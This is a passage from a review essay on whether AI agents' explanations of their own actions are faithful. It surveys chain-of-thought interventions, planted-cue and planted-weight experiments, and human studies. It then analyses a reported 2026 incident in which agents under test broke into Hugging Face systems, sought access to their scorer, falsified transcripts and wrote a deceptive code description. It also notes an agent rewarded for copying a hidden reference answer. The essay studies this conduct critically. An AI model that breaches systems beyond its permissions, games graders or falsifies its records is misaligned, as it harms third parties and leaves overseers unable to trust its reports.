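### Replacing the reasoning with filler

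Removing or altering reasoning can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the reasoning's content. Mendi and Bent (2026) measured this in *Why2Speak*, using an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is correct about 13% of the time. When their main model, Qwen3-8B, decides without first writing out its reasoning, it speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent.

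Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking all the time, so the 27.7% can't be read as the share of decisions that depended on the missing half. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is evidence that the content also matters, because keeping half of the real reasoning preserved more of the original decisions than filler did. Mendi and Bent call this influence modest but reliable.

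They then used reinforcement learning to try to increase it. One version of the model received a reward for each correct decision. Another also received a 30% bonus if the decision changed when its reasoning was cut short. The difference between filler and half the reasoning was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three training runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three without it. None of these exceeds the untrained model's 12.6, likely because a model can earn the bonus by becoming sensitive to any interruption, regardless of what the missing text contained. The results also varied enough between runs that comparing only one run of each kind could easily mislead.

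Requiring reasons also changed the decisions. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to output only the decision scored 0.620 on a measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight, while the untrained model with reasoning scored 0.536. The decision-only model missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% for the reasoning model. An operator who switches from the decision-only model to the reasoning model gets an agent that is easier to audit but behaves quite differently.

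### Activations before and after the reasoning

Mendi and Bent also trained probes on the model's activations to find out when the decision forms. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random moment when the model speaks above a random moment when it stays silent, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Before the reasoning began, the probes scored 0.664, hardly better than a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation (0.631). They still scored between 0.64 and 0.68 three-quarters of the way through, then rose to 0.976 at the end. In the version trained to output only a decision, the probes scored 0.997 at the start.

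This suggests that the reasoning model reaches its decision late, while writing its reasoning, rather than simply justifying a decision it has already made. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reasoning may already state the decision by the end, and the probe could be picking that up. The probes also found some sign of the decision before the reasoning when they were used on full-length conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

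The dataset labels each conversation with one of five reasons for speaking, such as correcting a fact or identifying a source. GPT-5 read the model's reasoning and assigned it to one of the same five categories. The category matched the dataset's label in 37.8% of cases for the untrained model, 42.5% after training for accuracy and 47.4% after training with the bonus.

The increase from 0.378 to 0.474 shows at most that the model became better at naming the correct reason to speak. It could have done this by understanding conversations better, without any insight into why it spoke. The increase itself is also uncertain, because two people who sorted 120 samples into the categories agreed on only 38.3% of them.

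Probes of the model's activations from before the reasoning identified the dataset's reason 50.6% of the time, with 20% expected by chance, so the activations contained information about what the conversation needed. To test whether they also contained the reason the model was about to state, Mendi and Bent looked at the 82 to 89 cases per version in which that reason differed from the dataset's.

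| Version | When probed | Probe matches dataset's reason (%) | Probe matches stated reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Before reasoning | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| Untrained | After reasoning | 20.2 | 40.4 |
| Trained for accuracy | Before reasoning | 20.2 | 51.2 |
| Trained for accuracy | After reasoning | 14.3 | 51.2 |
| Trained with bonus | Before reasoning | 36.6 | 29.3 |
| Trained with bonus | After reasoning | 19.5 | 39.0 |

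In the untrained version and the one trained with the bonus, the probe results tended to match the stated reason only after the model had written it, when the probes may have been picking up the text itself. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model constructs its reason as it writes. The version trained for accuracy doesn't fit this conclusion well, because its probe results matched the stated reason in half the cases before the model had done any reasoning, though with so few cases this could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

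An agent that reasons before it acts can construct its reason along the way without fault, as long as the action then depends on that reason. Only an intervention can show whether it does. If the agent explained its action afterward, evidence that it constructed the reason while writing would suggest that it had made the explanation up.

### Planting a cue

In a planted-cue test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without a cue, such as "my teacher mentioned that the answer is C". If the answer changes, the cue influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used such tests to show that models can follow a cue without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length also leave out cues that influenced their answers.

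The simplest score is the share of influenced answers whose explanations mention the cue. A model could get a perfect score by mentioning every cue, including those that had no effect. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a score called Phi-CCT, which also counts the cases where the cue made no difference. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the cue changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. If a is the number of cases where both are true, b where the cue had an effect but the explanation omits it, c where the explanation mentions a cue that had no effect, and d where neither is true, then

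Phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A score of 1 means that explanations mention the cue exactly when it had an effect, and 0 means that mentions are unrelated to whether it had one. When half the cues have an effect and both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.664 means that explanations are correct in about 83% of cases.

Cheah and colleagues tested two small models (8 billion parameters each) with two kinds of cue: an opinion in favour of a wrong answer and a random word inserted into the question. The models explained their answers only after giving them. Before any special training, scores for the test questions ranged from 0.038 to 0.210, so the explanations showed little sign of what had changed the answers. This result may not hold for current frontier models.

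### Rewarding disclosure

Cheah and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each explanation that mentioned an influential cue or left out one that had no effect. The table shows the Phi-CCT scores.

| Model and cue | Before training | After training | After training, on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |
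| Llama 3.1 8B, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |

Training clearly changed what the models disclose. For opinions, at least some of the improvement carried over to datasets the models had not trained on, but for random words almost none did.

But a model could score well on opinions without access to its own decision process. The explanation comes after the answer, so the model can compare the answer with the opinion. If the teacher favoured C and the answer is C, the opinion probably had an effect, and if the answer is A, it probably didn't. Anyone reading the page could apply the same rule. The researchers checked whether the models were gaming the reward by shortening their explanations or copying the question, but neither check would reveal this. There is no similar rule for random words, which may partly explain why those scores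 are lower.

Mentioning an inserted word is also easier than acknowledging that it changed the answer. In one question, inserting "tutorially" changed the option "give directions in an organized fashion" to "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion", and Llama switched to a different option. After training, its explanation was that the speaker would carry on without giving directions in a tutorially organized fashion. This explanation earned the full reward because it included the word, although it did not state that the word had changed the answer.

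Another weakness is that the training labels weren't updated as the model changed. The program determined only once, from the untrained model, which cues changed the answer. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. It is hard to know how serious this problem is, because they write in one section that the final scores use the trained model's own decisions, but in the limitations section that they use the original model's.

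They also tested whether training on one kind of cue transferred to the other. They write in the text that Llama scored 0.178 for opinions after training on random words, and take this as a hint that it had learned a general rule about disclosure. But in the results table, 0.178 is the score for random words after training on opinions, and the score for opinions after training on random words is only 0.057.

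In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. Qwen3-8B's replies about random words correlated with the truth at 0.552 on test questions. When models trained this way were asked to explain an answer in their own words, they still failed to mention the influences they could detect. An auditor may therefore learn more by asking about a specific factor than by reading a general explanation.

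Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the one word that mattered most to a classification. The researchers identified that word by masking each word in turn and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer fell. Their score is the share of explanations for which masking the named word changes the answer. On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, training raised this score from 0.120 to 0.300 in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 0.140 to 0.255 in one with 13 billion.

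Even the best possible scores on this test are low, because a message with two angry words can still be classified as negative when either one is masked. The explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for training scored only 0.342 and 0.304. A model could also score well by learning which words usually signal a sentiment, since "hate" is a good guess for why any classifier called a message negative.

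### Planting the weights

None of these tests checks whether a stated number, such as the "influence 0.8" in a triggered-action statement, is correct. Checking that requires a setting where someone knows the real coefficients. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such a setting in *Self-Interpretability* by training randomly chosen weights into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

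They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. An option's score is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are its attributes, rescaled to be comparable, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. Macbeth always picks the option with the higher score. Since the weights are random, he is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

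The experiment then had three steps:

1. **Train the choices.** The models were fine-tuned on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
2. **Measure the weights in use.** Each model made 50 new choices for each decision-maker. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which finds the five weights that best predict the choices from the differences between the options.
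3. **Ask for the weights.** In separate conversations, each model considered ten more pairs of options per decision-maker and reported how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without stating a choice. The researchers averaged the ten reports.

The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
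| Reported weights and weights in use | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by the original models and the trained models' weights in use | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models had learned the preferences and could report them moderately well. They could not have guessed the weights from common sense, as the near-zero correlations for the original models confirm. They also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports.

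Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights by showing them the correct weights for half of the decision-makers. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. According to the paper, the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

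The training also helped with 100 new decision-makers whose preferences nobody had planted. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights are no longer random. A model that chooses a quiet flat because most people like quiet can use the same common sense to report a high weight for quiet.

### What a correlation of 0.54 means for one coefficient

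A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights in use, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. If the weights and reports followed a bell-shaped distribution, a report would get the direction of an attribute's influence right only about 68% of the time at 0.54 and 76% at 0.74. The reports are therefore informative, but an auditor shouldn't rely on any single report.

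Correlation also doesn't measure scale. If a model halved every weight it reported, the correlation would stay the same, but an influence of 0.8 would be reported as 0.4. In addition, each figure in the experiment averages ten reports, while an agent explaining its actions as it goes would usually give one.

The reported weights describe how a model chooses in general, so they are reasons in the behaviour. They don't explain a particular choice. If a sentence in the prompt had swayed one of Macbeth's decisions, a model could have reported his usual weights correctly and still missed the cause of that decision. Testing for this would require planting both weights and a cue in the same model.

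### Whether the report and the choice have a common source

Plunkett and colleagues state that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training the models on choices might also have taught them to describe the preferences behind those choices without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same objection, that the models may have reported a stored fact about themselves without monitoring how they made a decision.

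Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, using openly available models whose internals they could examine. Plunkett worked on both papers, so the second study is not an independent replication.

The researchers trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 decision-makers. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the planted weights and the weights the models used. Only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

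In a better-tuned run, the largest model learned to choose well long before it learned to report accurately. By step 1,000 of training, the weights it used to make choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights it used. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor could therefore see two versions of an agent act almost identically while only one describes its behaviour accurately. The researchers also tried two sizes of Gemma 4, and the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, reported accurately without the delay.

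Atkinson and colleagues think the difference is related to where a model stores its preferences. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the preferences seemed to move 5 to 6 layers earlier as the reports improved. This may make them available to the mechanisms that turn information into words. In support of this, a model with 14 billion parameters reported much more accurately when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

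To test whether reports and choices share a source, the researchers trained small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, each for one new decision-maker. They made 32 pairs, each with one adapter on the step-3,000 model that produced accurate reports and one on the step-1,000 model that did not. They scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters that produced accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

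They confirmed this by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of its effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of that effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a stated coefficient can come from the same source as the choice it describes. Auditors can't yet use it to test a single agent, because the similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. All the accurate reporters were also based on the later model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier model, so other differences between the models may have contributed to the result.

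The result also does not rule out that the model stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and used it both to choose and to report. The report would then be true because it drew on the same fact as the choice, which may be all an auditor needs, but the model would not be observing its own decisions. In both experiments, the models learned the preferences from examples of choices, so neither experiment tested whether an agent can report weights it acquired by reinforcement learning.

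### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of themselves. Most tests change the input and see whether the answer changes, and they give three reasons why this can mislead:

- A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change may be random.
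- Small edits that mean nothing to a person, such as a missing comma, can change the answer.
- A model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or react to an edited input because it looks unnatural.

Repeating each test and comparing probabilities is a familiar remedy for the first problem. The second problem is more serious for some experiments than for others. When a random adverb changes an answer, the model may have been so close to undecided that any edit would have changed its answer. It isn't obvious that a faithful explanation should then mention the adverb. Adding a different irrelevant word as a control would help, just as filler helped Mendi and Bent.

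The third problem partly counts in favour of testing. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may well be wrong if it names a word in the input and removing that word doesn't change the answer. The planted-weight experiments avoid much of the criticism because they average over many choices and reports and compare those averages with weights that the researchers chose, rather than judging an explanation by editing one input.

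Herrewijnen and colleagues also claim that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs. That is too strong if Atkinson and colleagues are right that some models use the same weights to choose and to report. *Why2Speak* clearly supports another claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues, that asking for an explanation can change the decision.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action. A doctor, for example, could evaluate a model's explanation as an argument without assuming that it describes how the model reached its answer. This standard seems sensible when the person can check the argument independently, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know what an agent will do when a sensor fails. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful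 explanation.

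## Studies of people who were given the explanations

Some researchers have tested explanations on people as well as on agents. Their experiments can measure four outcomes:

- **Prediction:** whether people can tell what the agent will do next.
- **Satisfaction:** whether people find the explanation clear, complete or helpful.
- **Trust:** whether people feel confident in the agent.
- **Error detection:** whether people notice that an explanation is wrong.

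Only error detection is part of an auditor's job. Predicting the agent's behavior can help indirectly, because someone who can do this may notice when a stated reason doesn't fit what the agent does. Satisfaction and trust reflect how people received the explanation, and they can be much the same whether it is true or false.

### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent on 120 people, whom they recruited online and divided equally into four groups. Participants watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. Those in the groups that received explanations could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. They scored two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know", so someone who always gave that answer would score 8 out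 of 16.

| Explanation | Mean score | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | – |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |

When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the means hardly changed. With that scoring, people given the standard causal explanations got about 5.5 out of eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people given no explanations. The explanations helped, but people who had them still got almost a third of the predictions wrong.

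However, people can predict actions well from a false reason if it usually occurs together with the true one, as high load does with high temperature in the cooling log. The StarCraft clips came from ordinary play. A better test for auditing would use situations where only one of the two reasons is present, such as high load in a cool room.

Gajcin's doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studied two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the situation that would alter the action ("if the temperature had been low, the fan would have stayed off"), and a semifactual explanation names one that would not ("even if the load had been low, the fan would have come on"). An auditor could check either claim by replaying the situation with the change made, and the semifactual one would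 contradict the explanation that the fan was "triggered by high server load".

More than 150 people took part in the counterfactual study, in which an agent on a small grid had to shoot a dragon and could chop down obstacles in its way. One group saw counterfactuals from Gajcin's method, which searches for situations the agent could reach in a few steps, and predicted 76.19% of the agent's actions correctly. The other group saw situations generated by a neural network and predicted 70.94% correctly, a significant difference (p = 0.0185). Gajcin's method took about 44 seconds per decision in this simple game, so its explanations would suit a later review better than a control loop.

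*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes the semifactual study, which divided 90 people into three groups. Two groups saw explanations from the new methods and predicted 77.58% and 75.00% of actions correctly. The third saw explanations from an existing method and predicted 68.62% correctly. These differences were not significant, but the groups may have been too small to show an effect, since the largest difference is bigger than the significant one in the counterfactual study. Every group saw explanations, so the study can't show whether semifactual explanations are better than none.

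Zhang and colleagues tested the causal graphs from CausalXRL on eight people, each with more than seven years' experience of real-time strategy games. Each expert answered different questions with and without a causal graph of the current state. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see Shapley-based scores for the features. The experts got 8 out of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it.

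Zhang and colleagues warn that the study was not designed to have enough statistical power to compare the conditions. If each expert gave one answer in each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. Under a sign test, a split this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight.

The questions were also close to the content of the graph. One asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if red increased its number of Heavies, which is the kind of effect the graph's arrows are meant to show. The result suggests that experts can read the graph and that the graph gave the right answer in the chosen examples, but it doesn't show that the experts would have noticed a wrong arrow.

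### Satisfaction and trust

People who predict better with an explanation don't always rate it higher. Madumal and colleagues' participants predicted best with causal explanations, but didn't clearly feel that these helped them understand the agent better than explanations that only named variables. On a five-point scale, the difference in those ratings was 0.4 points and not significant (p = 0.316). They did rate the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points higher for being satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete.

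None of the four trust measures in that study differed significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't, an explanation that raised people's trust would have misled them.

The Dublin thesis reports that users rated semifactuals highly, but this means only that the scores were above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three methods. For counterfactuals, people found explanations from Gajcin's method more useful, detailed and complete than the neural network's, but not significantly more trustworthy or reliable.

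The strategy-game experts in Zhang and colleagues' study gave much higher ratings, including an average of 4.75 out of 5 for the statement that CausalXRL's local explanations "are consistent with the agents' strategies". The experts could compare the graph with the play they had watched, but not with the policy's computation. One expert said that the directed links, which the Shapley-based scores lack, made them more confident in predicting the agent, though incorrect links could have the same effect.

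Gyevnar and colleagues compared explanations from CEMA, their system for self-driving cars, with ones written by people. First, 54 participants watched animated traffic scenes and wrote down why the car had acted as it did. Another 200 people then rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones.

CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as the human ones. They scored significantly higher when the raters couldn't see which explanations came from CEMA, but not when the researchers highlighted CEMA's. Half of the raters answered questions about trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, a small but significant difference. The second group had read both human and CEMA explanations, so the difference can't be credited to CEMA alone.

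The human writers had seen only the animation, so they had to infer the car's reasons without knowing how its planner worked. CEMA's explanations matched theirs in the ratings, but this shows only that they sound as convincing as a good onlooker's, and the evidence that CEMA picks the right causes has to come from the simulations.

### Why a preference is not evidence of truth

Nashed and colleagues ran two studies, each with about 200 people, of explanations for a car's behavior in simulated highway traffic. The car followed a policy that a planner had computed in advance. In the first study, people watched three clips and ranked seven explanations of each by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four explanations came from the researchers' causal framework and three from older heuristic methods.

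Whenever two explanations used the same type of information, people preferred the causal one. But they ranked an older method that cited features of the traffic above two of the four causal explanations, which cited the planner's rewards and its transition probabilities. The same framework produced all four, so people's preferences among them probably reflect which kinds of reason they find helpful rather than how well the reasons are supported.

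The wording also differed in other ways. In one example, an older method explained a move to the right by stating only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the estimated time to a collision in that lane was two seconds and that the right lane was empty. This made it longer and more complete, and gave it a number. The study did not vary these features separately, so it can't show whether the number made the explanation more convincing.

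Nashed and colleagues used the word "because" in every explanation to keep the wording consistent, even though many of the older methods were not presented as ways to identify causes. Consistent wording is reasonable in a study of preferences, but it meant readers couldn't tell from the wording whether an explanation came from a causal analysis or a heuristic.

In the second study, people imagined being either a passenger or a driver who could take control. They rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. Ratings of trust and understanding were strongly correlated (0.68). The study did not test understanding, so the correlation could mean that people trust a car they understand, or that a pleasing explanation raises both ratings. Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports of trust have known weaknesses.

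More fundamentally, ratings cannot establish that an explanation is true, because participants may see the same thing whether it is true or false. Suppose one cooling agent starts its fan when temperature is high, and another starts it when server load is high. A participant watches a clip in which both readings are high and the fan comes on, then reads the explanation "triggered by high server load". The clip and explanation are the same for both agents, so the average ratings will be the same, but the explanation is true only of the second agent. Recruiting more participants would make the average more precise, but it still would not show which agent was in the clip.

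### Noticing a wrong explanation

None of these studies mixed in deliberately false explanations and measured how many of them participants caught, so they can't show whether fluent wording or a precise figure such as "influence 0.8" makes people more likely to believe a false reason. Some of their results are relevant to how well people detect problems.

The neural network in Gajcin's counterfactual study often generated situations that the game's rules don't allow. Only 32.17% of its counterfactuals for the grid game were realistic. If the examples shown to participants were typical, most of them depicted impossible situations. Yet participants did not rate these explanations significantly less trustworthy (p = 0.79) than explanations that were always realistic. A careful reader could have noticed this defect from the rules, although it doesn't make the explanations false, because the policy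 would still choose a different action if given that input.

Participants in the same study also had to tell apart agents with different preferences, which is closer to an audit than predicting one action. Those who had seen Gajcin's counterfactuals chose the correct agent 53.17% of the time, compared with 58.62% for those who had seen the neural network's. The difference was not significant, and guessing between two agents would be correct 50% of the time. Gajcin suggests that explanations of single decisions may not reveal an agent's general preferences. An auditor who reads a few triggered-action statements may likewise struggle to notice that they describe a different version of the agent.

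An exchange in the CausalXRL study shows how easily an interpretation can settle a doubt without a test. One expert was puzzled by the two negative arrows between blue Ranged units and blue Heavies, which disappeared from the global graph under a stricter threshold. The experimenter explained the arrows as a trade-off in production, and the expert found this clear and valid. The trade-off may still be real, but the expert had questioned one of the less certain parts of the explanation.

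Researchers could test error detection directly using recorded decisions whose triggers they have confirmed by replay. In half of the explanations, they would replace the true trigger with another reading that was also high but made no difference to the action. Some participants would see plain sentences, some fluent ones, and some a sentence with a number. The researchers would count how many false explanations each group caught and how many true ones it wrongly rejected. They would need the second count because someone who rejected every explanation would catch every false one.

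### What people contribute to an audit

Even unreliable suspicion can help an auditor decide where to look. Suppose an operator has issued 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and a reviewer flags half of the false ones and a tenth of the true ones. The reviewer flags 25 false statements and 95 true ones. Replaying these 120 decisions exposes 25 errors, assuming that each replay is decisive, while replaying 120 decisions at random would expose six on average. (These rates are invented.)

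The auditor would still need a random sample, because the 25 false statements the reviewer missed are likely to be the most plausible ones. The auditor also can't tell from the flagged statements how common errors are across the whole log.

People can also notice that a variable is missing, which replaying the recorded inputs would not reveal. For example, a technician who knows that the afternoon sun heats the server room can ask why the log has no column for it.

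People also have to judge what a true explanation reveals. Gajcin describes a 2019 study by Olson and colleagues that used counterfactuals to help people recognize game-playing agents that relied on artificially inserted pixels. The pixels influenced these agents' actions, so an accurate explanation would mention them. A person who knows the game can see that an agent shouldn't depend on them.

Nashed and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent rewarded for being repaired kept returning for repairs. The causal analysis correctly identified which rewards affected the agent's choice of action, but only someone who knows what the agent was supposed to do can recognize that its objective was badly specified.

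## Records from agents in use, and what the law requires of them

Researchers choose the agent and the task in an experiment and can run both again, but investigators of an incident have only the records that somebody kept. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents weren't serving customers, but they had written down their reasoning as they acted, and outsiders then had to work out why the agents had broken in.

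### What the investigators had

The outsiders' account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but no payment, and could remove confidential information from their report.

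They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and chain of thought of a single agent. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model, and the rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it or run a replay audit. Instead, they had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote and did.

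METR found a good way to check whether the records were complete. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could match only three of those 15 to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR matched 93 to the exact actions that posted them and six more to the agents that probably wrote them. It estimated that the transcripts now covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor with two separately kept records can run the same check.

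The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from the points where a clock time appeared. To test the estimates, it hid known times and predicted them from the known times around them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, and an error that large could make a supposed cause appear to come after its effect.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

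METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining, and label every motive they expressed.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer (the program that graded the test) or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
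| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The model also picked a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to understand the scorer more than to steal answers.

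OpenAI described the motive differently in a technical report published the same day, 26 August. It said the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and it classed the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Fortune (2026) reported a third interpretation, from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account. He thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

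The counts are compatible with both METR's account and OpenAI's, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the top two motives. METR also notes that the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn how the scorer worked. Nobody can tell from the counts whether an agent with both motives would have joined if it had had only one. Testing that would mean running the agents again after, for example, giving them the scorer's code.

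The agents were interested in the scorer because they had read a paper about the test and mistakenly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have passed with an answer they had already worked out. The reason "Because the scorer will read my transcript" was therefore false, but it may well be what led the agents to act. An auditor who rejected every stated reason that didn't match the facts would have discarded one of the most informative ones.

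OpenAI also had evidence that did not depend on what the agents wrote. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This supports "because the task was impossible" as a reason for the behaviour, but it isn't conclusive. Agents also joined the board more often when they were allowed to reason for longer, so agents with unsolvable tasks may have joined simply because they kept going for longer.

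OpenAI then ran an experiment closer to an intervention, measuring how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the test with and without the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The instructions and software changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

### How sure the investigators were

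METR calls its answers preliminary. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so METR left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, including mistakes that METR took some time to catch. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

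Some of the records were also false, because agents had learned to make a transcript show something other than what had run. METR found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, though METR can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

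The agents showed no similar tendency to falsify their chains of thought. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them, so the agents may never have learned to expect that anyone would grade what they wrote there. If that is right, the chains of thought were the most candid part of the record because of a decision about training, and a different decision could make them less candid.

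METR also looked for motives the agents might have been expected to express, and found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did. An agent can have a motive without writing it down, however, so these searches are better evidence of what the agents wrote than of what influenced them.

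The agreed scope excluded several questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour, and it accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI reviewed its own training records and found a case in which an agent had copied a hidden reference program into its answer and was rewarded for it. It found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, but it too relied on reading chains of thought.

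People outside OpenAI can check little of this for themselves. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others.

In a post reproduced by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had reached "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, and expected such work to get harder. One wrong label hardly changes an aggregate count of 97, but it may be the only evidence available to someone auditing the agent it describes.

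### A newer model's written reasoning

After the incident, OpenAI decided to rely more on chains of thought. In its August report, the company describes plans to monitor them wherever a model has access to tools. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

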